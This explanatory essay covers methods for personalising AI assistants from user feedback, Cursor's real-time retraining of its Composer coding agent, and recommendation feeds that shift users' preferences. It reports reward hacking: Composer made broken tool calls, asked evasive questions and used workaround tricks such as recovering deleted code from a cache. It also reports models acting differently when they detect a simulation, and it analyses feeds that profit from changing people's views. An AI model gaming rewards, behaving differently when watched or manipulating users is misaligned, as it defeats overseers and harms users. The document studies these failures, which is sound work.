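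A few weeks later, she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with the tablets. The assistant writes a page, and she replies, "I only needed a yes or no." She may have changed her mind about medical questions, or she may be standing in a pharmacy and need a quick answer. The assistant should give her the short answer but keep the exception for long medical answers, unless she asks for short ones several times.

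PAHF could easily drop the exception at this point, because it is designed to update after a single correction. That is the best policy in the proof, which assumes that every correction is accurate, but Liang and colleagues say their method doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. The program can add, find, list and overwrite notes, but the paper describes no function for deleting them. Overwriting a note discards its earlier wording, so the assistant can't undo a bad merge.

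### Learning from the next message

A note works only if the model finds it and follows it. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, called SDPO, changes the model itself. As with the user who wanted only YES or NO, it compares how probable each word of an answer was before and after the model sees the user's reply. The score for word *i* is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

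where *x* is the conversation so far, *y*ᵢ is the word, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the words before it, and *o* is the user's next message. Training then shifts the weights θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,A_i\right]$$

This update has the same form as Cursor Tab's, except that each word gets its own score, whereas Tab gives one reward to a whole suggestion. Suppose the assistant drafts an email to a colleague starting with "Hey", and the user asks for a formal tone. If the probability of "Hey" was originally 0.4 and falls to 0.02 when the model is also given the request, its score is ln(0.02/0.4), or about −3. A neutral word such as "project" might go from 0.30 to 0.33 and score about 0.1. The update therefore makes "Hey" much less likely in similar emails and leaves "project" almost unchanged. If the user had instead asked an unrelated question,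 such as what 27 × 4 is, all the scores would have been close to zero.

To test personalisation, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to summarise texts for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A second model played the user and judged the results by comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's on 256 new prompts. The trained model won more than 85% of the comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200, where 50% would mean no difference. Its weights changed once every 16 interactions, so it passed 85% after about three updates.

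That is fast, but the original model did about as well when the researchers put the user's profile in its prompt. Someone who can describe what she likes in a sentence may therefore gain little from this kind of training. It would be more valuable for people who recognise a good answer but can't say why. The experiment did not test it on such people, because the simulated user worked from a written description. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual correctness, so it would not have penalised a summary for leaving out an important fact to save space.

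In another test, the researchers introduced three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The simulated user disliked emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and long or heavily formatted answers. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones, which is evidence that it can avoid the common problem of losing old skills while learning new ones. But all three preferences call for plainer answers, so they hardly conflict. The test doesn't show whether the model could learn to be brief about stains and thorough about tablets.

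### Learning from real conversations

Real people rarely comment on an assistant's style after each answer. Jin and colleagues classified the messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 36% of the messages that followed an answer repeated the request with some feedback, and 55% made a new one. Fewer than 2% expressed satisfaction, since satisfied people often leave. At the 36% rate, it would take about 140 follow-ups to get 50 messages with feedback, and many of those 50 would concern the content rather than the style. One person, for example, asked for 20 more ideas for a children's summer camp and wanted them to be creative.

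Their method, RLHI, uses these messages in two ways. If someone complains, the model rewrites its answer to address the complaint, and RLHI trains it to favour the rewrite over the original. If there is no complaint, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them, and RLHI trains the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. In both cases, the training data include a persona, which is a list of up to five points about how the person likes the assistant to respond. A language model compiles this list from the person's earlier conversations. All users share one set of weights, and the persona adapts the model to each of them.

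The researchers then compared answers from untrained and trained models with the ones ChatGPT had originally given to 100 people. A language model judged which answer fitted each person better. With a persona in the prompt, the untrained model won 39.8% of the comparisons, a model trained with rewards that ignored the persona won 54.2%, and one trained with personal rewards won 62.3%. Rewards that ignored the persona thus produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

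The remaining eight points are harder to interpret, because the judge inferred what each person wanted from the same conversations that the assistant had used. If both made the same wrong inference, the judge would count the answer as a good fit. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to rate 50 answers each. The raters preferred the two versions of RLHI to the untrained model in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. But they were judging answers to other people's questions, and the comparison doesn't separate personalisation from general quality.

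RLHI also did not learn during the conversations. Jin and colleagues kept what the users had written but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from a Llama model. A complaint could therefore be paired with an answer it didn't apply to. For example, one user objected that an essay fell short of 2,000 words, but Llama's replacement could have been long enough.

Partly for such reasons, the results depended heavily on filtering the data. Training on rewrites improved the overall score by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. One filter discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original answer. This protects the model from harmful or confused feedback, but it could also discard corrections from a user with unusual tastes. The reward model takes the user's persona into account, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

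SDPO seems to depend less on filtering. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on general instruction-following tests even when they chose the conversations at random. This may be because an irrelevant reply produces almost no update in SDPO, whereas RLHI has to turn each apparent complaint into a rewrite. The experiment pooled all users' data, so it shows that real replies contain useful information but not that the model learned what any one person wanted.

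### Choosing between ready-made styles

An assistant can avoid interpreting messages by showing the user two answers and letting her pick one, as exoskeleton wearers did with gaits. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies this idea to a tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. A simulated student asks 24 questions in a session. The program answers each one in two of the six styles, and the student chooses between the answers.

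The program models the student's choices as depending on a steady liking for each style, and she may also prefer whichever style suits the question. A separate model scores how well each style suits a question before the tutor answers it. The program then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the student's choices to estimate seven numbers, one for her liking of each style and one for how closely she follows these scores.

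For each new student, the program starts with how earlier students' preferences varied, much as IntelligentPooling did for exercise prompts. Because comparisons with earlier students can be misleading, it relies on them only while they predict choices better than learning from each student alone. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the program without this safeguard did 13% worse than an agent that learned about each user separately.

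Puech and colleagues measure the program's performance by its regret, which here adds up the value lost on both of the answers that the student sees. If *U*\* is the value of the best of the six answers and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the values of the two on display, the regret for one question is

$$r=2U^*-U_1-U_2$$

Since the program must show two different styles, even a perfect program would have some regret. Excess regret is the amount above this minimum. Suppose the six answers are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 to a student. The best pair has a regret of 0.1. A random pair has an average regret of 0.67, so its excess is 0.57. If the program shows the second- and third-best answers, its regret is 0.4 and its excess is 0.3, which is 47% less than for random pairs.

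The actual program achieved a similar reduction, removing 48% of the excess regret for students based on eight new handwritten profiles, and 44% and 46% for two groups of 350 students whose profiles combined different traits. When it learned about each student separately, it removed only 27% to 30%, so data from earlier students helped.

A simple menu might still do better. If each student had seen her best fixed pair of styles throughout, the reduction in regret would have been between 66% and 76%. The researchers found these pairs with hindsight, and a real student may not know at the start which styles she likes. She might find out by trying each of the six once, but nobody has compared the program with that approach. Regret also doesn't include the effort of reading two answers to every question.

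Puech and colleagues warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning, and they did not measure educational outcomes.

### Changing and undoing what the assistant has learned

When a user's preferences change, PAHF can adapt after one clear correction, while a model trained with SDPO has to unlearn its old habits. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO by switching a simulated user's preference from concise, casual answers to detailed, professional ones after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. But this user complained whenever the style was wrong, and the model would have had nothing to learn from a user who read on without commenting.

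Puech's program assumes that preferences stay fixed during a session and gives all choices equal weight. A student who chose proofs for 12 questions and then wanted worked examples would need most of the remaining 12 questions to outweigh her earlier choices. RLHI could adapt by rewriting the persona as new conversations come in, but the prompt that produces the persona includes no instruction to favour recent messages. Jin and colleagues didn't test a reversal in preferences.

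Notes are the easiest to inspect because they are ordinary sentences. A company could let the user read, edit and delete them. It could do the same with an RLHI persona, although the user still couldn't see how the shared weights respond to it. Puech's tutor could list its six styles and let the student choose one. The researchers recommend that a real tutor let students see and change the style.

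Changes to the weights are much harder for her to see or reverse. She can keep objecting until the behaviour changes, or the company can restore an earlier copy of the model, which would also erase everything useful it has learned since. A developer can use the word scores to show which words an update favoured or penalised. This could explain why the assistant has become so formal, but only if the company keeps the records. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a user could gradually steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method doesn't distinguish such feedback from legitimate corrections.

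None of these studies had people use the controls, so it is unknown whether they would check their notes or notice a wrong one.

### What a simulated user can't show

The tests of PAHF, SDPO's personalisation and Puech's tutor all used language models with written profiles as simulated users. RLHI learned from real conversations, but only afterwards. None of these studies therefore shows an assistant adapting to a real person during their conversations.

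Simulated users are useful for testing whether a method works at all. Researchers can give an agent the same user twice, reverse a preference at a chosen moment and know what the right answer was. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulators were more uniform and cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

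*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of user simulator alone changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so an assistant tuned on simulated users could serve these speakers worse without its developers noticing.

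The users in the personalisation studies are even easier to learn from than this. In one PAHF example, the simulated user says, "I changed my previous preference for herbal tea, but now I prefer coffee." Most people would just ask for coffee, and the agent would have to work out whether they wanted it today or from now on. The prompt for SDPO's simulated user limits its comments to its profile, so the user never mixes a complaint about tone with one about a factual error.

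Simulating students from written profiles also assumes that each student has a definite preference. Two of the paper's three authors read the same profiles and judged which of two answers each student would prefer. They agreed with each other on only 69.6% of 204 comparisons. The simulated students agreed with each of them slightly more often, at 74.0% and 73.0%, which is reassuring about the simulation. But the disagreement between the two authors also means that the profiles often didn't determine which answer a student would prefer, so the language model had to fill in a preference. A real student might not have a preference until she has seen both answers, and might choose differently the next day.

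A simulated user with a fixed preference keeps the same profile whatever the assistant does, so testing with one cannot reveal whether an assistant gradually changes what its users want, for example by getting them to like what it happens to offer. The simulated user also doesn't tire of clarifying questions, regret a choice the following week, or get worse at writing emails because an assistant drafts them all.

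## A coding agent retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor does part of its training on real users instead of simulated ones. Besides Tab, its code editor offers Composer, an agent that takes a written request such as a bug report, reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands to check the result. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the company's own account of how it retrains Composer on users' reactions, which they call real-time RL. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The published results predate the sale.

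### From a reaction to a new version

Composer learns most of its skills before any user sees it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training, in which the model attempts each coding task several times in a simulated copy of the editor and learns to favour the better attempts. Real-time RL then continues the training with real users. Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It tests the new version and releases it if the results show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

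Tab's reward is simple because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. But Composer may change six files, and she may keep four of the changes, rewrite one and delete the other. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula that turns such reactions into a reward. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures the company uses to compare versions of the software around the model. One is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. The other uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether she was satisfied. A request for a new feature suggests that she was, and a pasted error report suggests that she wasn't.

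The sessions have to come from the current model, or the training can overshoot. Suppose an old version put long comments in 80% of its code, users objected, and an update cut the figure to 20%, which suits them. Training on the old sessions again would push the figure towards zero, because those sessions contain the same objections. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason for releasing new versions so often.

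PEARL worked around the problem by giving some of the old rewards more weight, but its agent chose only one of 12 actions a day. Composer writes thousands of words in a session, and the corrections for each word multiply together. If a new model gives each of 1,000 words a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the whole sequence becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and that one session could outweigh all the others.

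The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, so if 80 in 100 survived before, about 82 survived afterwards. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and its post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The first two measures closely resemble the reactions the company trains on, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that programmers ended up with better code.

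### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing structured commands called tool calls. The company originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative rewards.

The learning rule can produce this result without any plan to cheat. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a real attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Most real attempts fail and earn a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. Discarding a broken call amounts to giving it a reward of zero, which is better than the expected loss from a real attempt, so no example ever makes broken calls less likely again.

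The company fixed the flaw by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed it. Heule and Katz describe alerts that could catch a similar problem. The company tracks how often each model's calls to each tool fail and investigates when the rate rises well above normal. A slow rise over many releases would be harder to catch if the company kept updating the rate it treats as normal.

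Even when the penalty for one bad call has the right sign, it is weak, because a session may contain hundreds of good calls. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction for a later model. The company inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake and trains the model towards what it would have written with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's reply in much the same way.

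### Questions that put off the work

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

To see why, suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, -1 for a bad edit and 0 for a question. By the same reasoning as for Tab's suggestions, Composer would do best to ask when its chance of a good edit is below 50% and to edit when it is above.

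In the real system the incentive never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the company had not intervened. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward but don't describe it. For example, a reward that penalized bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, because the model would then score at least as well by asking as by editing, however confident it was.

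Zero is a reasonable reward when Tab stays silent, since the programmer just keeps typing. When Composer asks a question, she has to stop and answer it, and the work still isn't done. But the company can't just penalise questions, because a good assistant also asks them when a request is ambiguous. An unnecessary question may look as sensible as a necessary one, and the difference is whether the answer helps.

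Suppose that the reward covers the rest of the session and that each question costs 0.1. Composer has a 60% chance of making a good edit straight away. If the request is ambiguous, her answer raises the chance to 90%. If the request is clear but the task is hard, her answer changes nothing. The average rewards are then:

| Request | Edit now | Ask, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.7 |
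| Clear but hard | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This reward favours the useful question over the evasive one, whereas a reward calculated only up to the question gives both zero. But if the user gets tired of the questions and writes the code herself, there is no edit to score, so the company would have to count abandoned requests as failures.

The company noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate. The share of edits that survived would have been a misleading measure here. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits, of which 54 survive, and 40 risky ones, of which 20 survive, so 74% survive overall. If it asks a question instead of making half of the risky edits, 64 out of 80 survive, or 80%. The measure improves although users get ten fewer edits that they would have kept. This is a good reason for the policy in Naman Jain's *How we compare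 model quality in Cursor* (2026) of looking for consistent movement across several measures instead of optimising any one.

### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that it is also easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that hacks the reward just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so their complaints serve, in effect, as bug reports.

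Training on real sessions has some advantages. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production. Using real sessions removes this difference between training and production. Users also notice some failures within minutes. If the code doesn't run, the programmer pastes the error into her next message, which gives the company evidence of the failure.

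Jackson and colleagues go further, writing that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking, which happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Both of Cursor's own cases involved real users. A user may well have complained about a broken call, but if the company discarded the example, the complaint would not have affected training.

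The argument is weakest when people accept work that they can't judge. Suppose a programmer asks for a login page and gets one that works but stores passwords insecurely. She moves on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as a strong sign that the agent did its job. The insecure code also counts towards the Keep Rate until someone finds the flaw. A persuasive summary of the changes could make her even less likely to check, a familiar problem with chatbots trained on approval. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as an increasingly important bottleneck in software development, which suggests that such cases will become more common.

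People may also keep work they know is poor. A programmer with a deadline will often leave a clumsy function alone if it runs. Her continued use of the agent doesn't prove that she is satisfied, either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Quentin Anthony, who took part in a study of developers using AI tools. He compares language models to a shortcut button that people may keep pressing even when it is unlikely to solve their problem.

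Simulated training is also less open to exploitation than Jackson and colleagues imply. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and had the model write it again. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to recover the definition of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor says its automated monitoring tools found these workarounds, with no users involved. Monitoring also caught the evasive questions in live use, so close monitoring by the company seems to matter at least as much as having real users.

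### Testing a new version every five hours

Before each release, the company runs the model on several sets of tests, including CursorBench. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says CursorBench's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, questions that call for an answer and no edits, and interruptions by the user. These are sensible tests for an agent that has learned to ask too many questions, though Cursor's engineers may not want the same things as its customers.

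Frequent releases make small declines hard to see. Suppose the tests can detect a drop of two points and each version is 0.2 points worse than the last. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, every one would pass, and after ten releases, or about two days, the model would be two points worse. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would solve this, unless the model behaved differently in tests than with users, as Cassano says it sometimes does in simulated training.

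For that reason Cursor also runs live comparisons, which Naman Jain says catch output that passes an automated grader but feels worse to a developer. But a five-hour cycle can only use reactions that arrive within five hours. Cursor could release more than 30 further versions before it learns whether code survives for a week.

Longer tasks will make this harder. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. They argue that feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because she would be judging a finished result. That may be right for results she can easily test. But a large change takes longer to review, and the company may have replaced the model by the time she reacts. Cursor has already weighted the training of its later model, Grok 4.7, towards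 tasks that take many hours.

### Fitting the average programmer

Real-time RL is pooled learning, so it fits Composer to its users as a group. Suppose the model often tidies up neighbouring code without being asked, and 70% of users keep the changes while 30% undo them. If the reward is +1 for a kept change and −1 for an undone one, the average reward is 0.4, and training makes the habit more common for everyone. A user in the minority can undo the changes every day and still see more of them, unless something in her code or request distinguishes her from the majority.

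The designers' assumptions about what annoys people also apply to everybody. Composer 2's main training, for example, subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the amount of text the model produces, the number of tool calls and similar measures of effort, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first three units of effort lose the model 2 points, but three more lose it only about 0.3 on a task that has already taken 99. The model therefore learns to be quick with easy requests and to take its time over hard ones. This seems a reasonable guess about what most programmers want, but someone who would rather wait longer for a more careful answer to an easy question gets the same trade-off.

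She can still write an instruction, such as "don't change code I haven't mentioned", and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the company tests how well the model follows users' rules. So Composer can adapt to her much as Kate's assistant does, by reading what she wants. The five-hour updates may also make it better at following such instructions.

Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. They argue that real-time RL suits this because the company can train on those users' sessions. But they also describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data. A firm with 50 programmers would supply few sessions in five hours, so its version would have to learn more slowly or use other firms' data as well, as IntelligentPooling did with users of exercise apps. Even then, the model would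 learn the firm's habits, and a new employee who codes differently from her colleagues would still be in the minority.

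## Recommendation feeds and preferences that the system can change

A programmer can run Composer's code to see whether it works. Social media users have no such test, because scrolling through a feed isn't a task that can succeed or fail. Social media companies therefore rely on engagement, meaning anything a user does with a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) write in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The designers of such feeds treat engagement as a revealed preference, so they assume that someone who watches a video to the end wanted to see it.

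### Longer visits and happier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption can fail even if the company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. He concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping he would move it out of reach.

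Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to the post in front of her, while system 2 considers whether the visit is worth her time. Each post has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. After each post, there is also a probability 1 − *q* that system 2 has had enough and gets nothing from further posts.

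An average visit then consists of 1/(1 − *q*) posts that she wanted, plus *p*/(1 − *p*) more that she saw only because system 1 kept her scrolling. If a wanted post is worth *v* to her and every post takes up time worth 1, her average net benefit from a visit is

$$B=\frac{v}{1-q}-\left(\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Suppose *v* is 2, and the company tries two changes to its feed:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
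|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive posts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More satisfying posts | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from six posts to nine, but one removes most of the benefit and the other nearly doubles it. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the posts more compulsive, every test of a new version will look like a success as visits grow to about ten posts. When *p* passes five in six, visits stop altogether, because System 2 also decides whether to open the app and no longer expects a visit to be worthwhile.

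Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that all compulsive content is bad for people. They say a feed can be like chips or like salad, and the company needs additional data to find out which. It could use return visits, because system 2 controls them in the model. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that does this.

The model is theoretical, and it defines what a person really wants as what system 2 wants. This definition is debatable because people's considered opinions about their own viewing can be too strict. Someone might say she should watch fewer comedies, although they are the best part of her evening. The model also assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so in the model a feed can exploit a weakness someone already has but can't create a new one.

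### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which is what Twitter's chronological timeline would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

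The table gives the average difference between the personalised and chronological timelines, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about political allies | +0.08 |
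| Wish to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The personalised timeline did slightly better than the chronological one overall but worse on politics, where it selected angrier tweets that people said they valued less. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised timeline. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm satisfied users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly for political content.

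They also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets she said she valued most. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the personalised one, mostly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that followed stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant but more one-sided.

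The analysis of this third timeline was exploratory, and the timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the feed had any. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards opponents sharply reduced hostile content and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side.

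The audit recorded how people felt just after reading each tweet, so it can't show whether their opinions changed or whether a month of such tweets would have made them want more.

### Do feeds change people's views?

For several years the best evidence suggested that recommendation feeds don't change people's political views. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the personalised feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation over periods of up to three months.

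Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that switching a feed off may not reveal how it changed people, because changes that began when they first used it may last after it is removed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the personalised or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

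Of the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the personalised one moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Among the roughly 3,800 people who had been using the personalised feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

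The accounts people followed help to explain the asymmetry. After switching to the personalised feed, 11.7% of participants followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. X gave users a simple way to turn personalisation off, but people who did so generally kept the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feed still reflected what the algorithm had once recommended.

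The asymmetry could also arise because the people who began on the chronological feed, the 24% who weren't using X's default, react differently from everyone else. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to a feed when they joined would separate the two explanations. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and the direction of the shift depends on what that platform's algorithm promoted at the time.

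Researchers have also changed people's attitudes by changing what the algorithm promotes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' rankings. One ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher, and another added news from reliable sources with varied political leanings.

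Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, although Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with opponents, and participants reported a slightly worse experience. The main result was significant at the usual 5% level, but it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, so it needs replication. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones.

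The 2025 paper *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* reports a controlled experiment on two design choices, rewarding engagement and personalising rankings. Together they made the audience more polarised and led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. This result concerns what people chose to read during the experiment, and those choices may not last.

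These experiments support the view that a feed can shift some attitudes slightly, but they don't show that any feed did so because the shift served its objective. An algorithm that predicts engagement with one post at a time may move people's opinions purely as a side effect. An objective has an influence incentive only if the changed person also yields more reward than the original one would have, and there is enough time for the difference to add up.

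### When the reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out when that happens. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward function that scores each step. This reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

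$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

*S* is the set of states of the outside world, and *A* is the set of actions the agent can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could reach, where each state of mind θ includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. *R*_θ is the score she would give each step if she were in state of mind θ. *T* gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the agent's action. The agent's actions can change θ here, whereas in the house-building game that AssistanceZero learned, θ was a goal that stayed fixed.

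Their main example is a man called Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. An appendix gives the full payoffs for an example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical:

| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
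|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob applies his scores to both situations. Bob as he is now never wants the feed to show him conspiracy theories, even if he starts believing them. Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them, so no policy is best according to both versions.

A feed trained on clicks settles this conflict without anyone having decided how. Each click comes from the person as she is at that moment, so the feed in effect maximises what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

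$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*H* is the optimisation horizon. If the feed always leaves Bob alone, it earns 10*H*. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 on the first step, while he still objects, and gains 100 on every step after that:

| Horizon | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
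| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob is therefore optimal only at horizons of three or more. The paper's main text agrees, but its appendix is inconsistent. One table lists the influence as optimal at every horizon. Another gives a minimum horizon of two for Bob but three for the identical example, although the payoffs support three for both.

If Bob objected more strongly, influencing him would still be optimal, but only over a longer horizon. If he scored the first push at −1,000, for example, the horizon would have to be at least 13. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best the agent could achieve without it, changing the person is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon.

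The theorem's condition matters because if Bob the conspiracy theorist scored the content at only 5, the feed would do better not to influence him at any horizon. Whether a real feed has an incentive to influence people thus depends on whether the people it changes become more engaged. In the X experiment, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to the personalised feed. But that could be because the feed showed them more interesting posts, so the result doesn't establish that their new opinions made them more engaged.

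### Is Bob better off?

Someone could accept the arithmetic but deny that there is a problem. If Bob's later scores are accurate, he ends up much happier, so perhaps the feed has benefited him.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this treats scores from two different states of mind as if they were on the same scale and could be added up. Philosophers dispute whether that makes sense even for a single person. Asking Bob to report how strongly he objects doesn't fix the problem either. If he knew the horizon, he could raise his objection until influencing him no longer raised the total. The later Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this forever.

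Including Bob's state of mind in the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers both versions, doesn't help either. The designers would still have to decide which version scores each step. The obvious choice is the version that exists at the time, but that is the real-time reward again.

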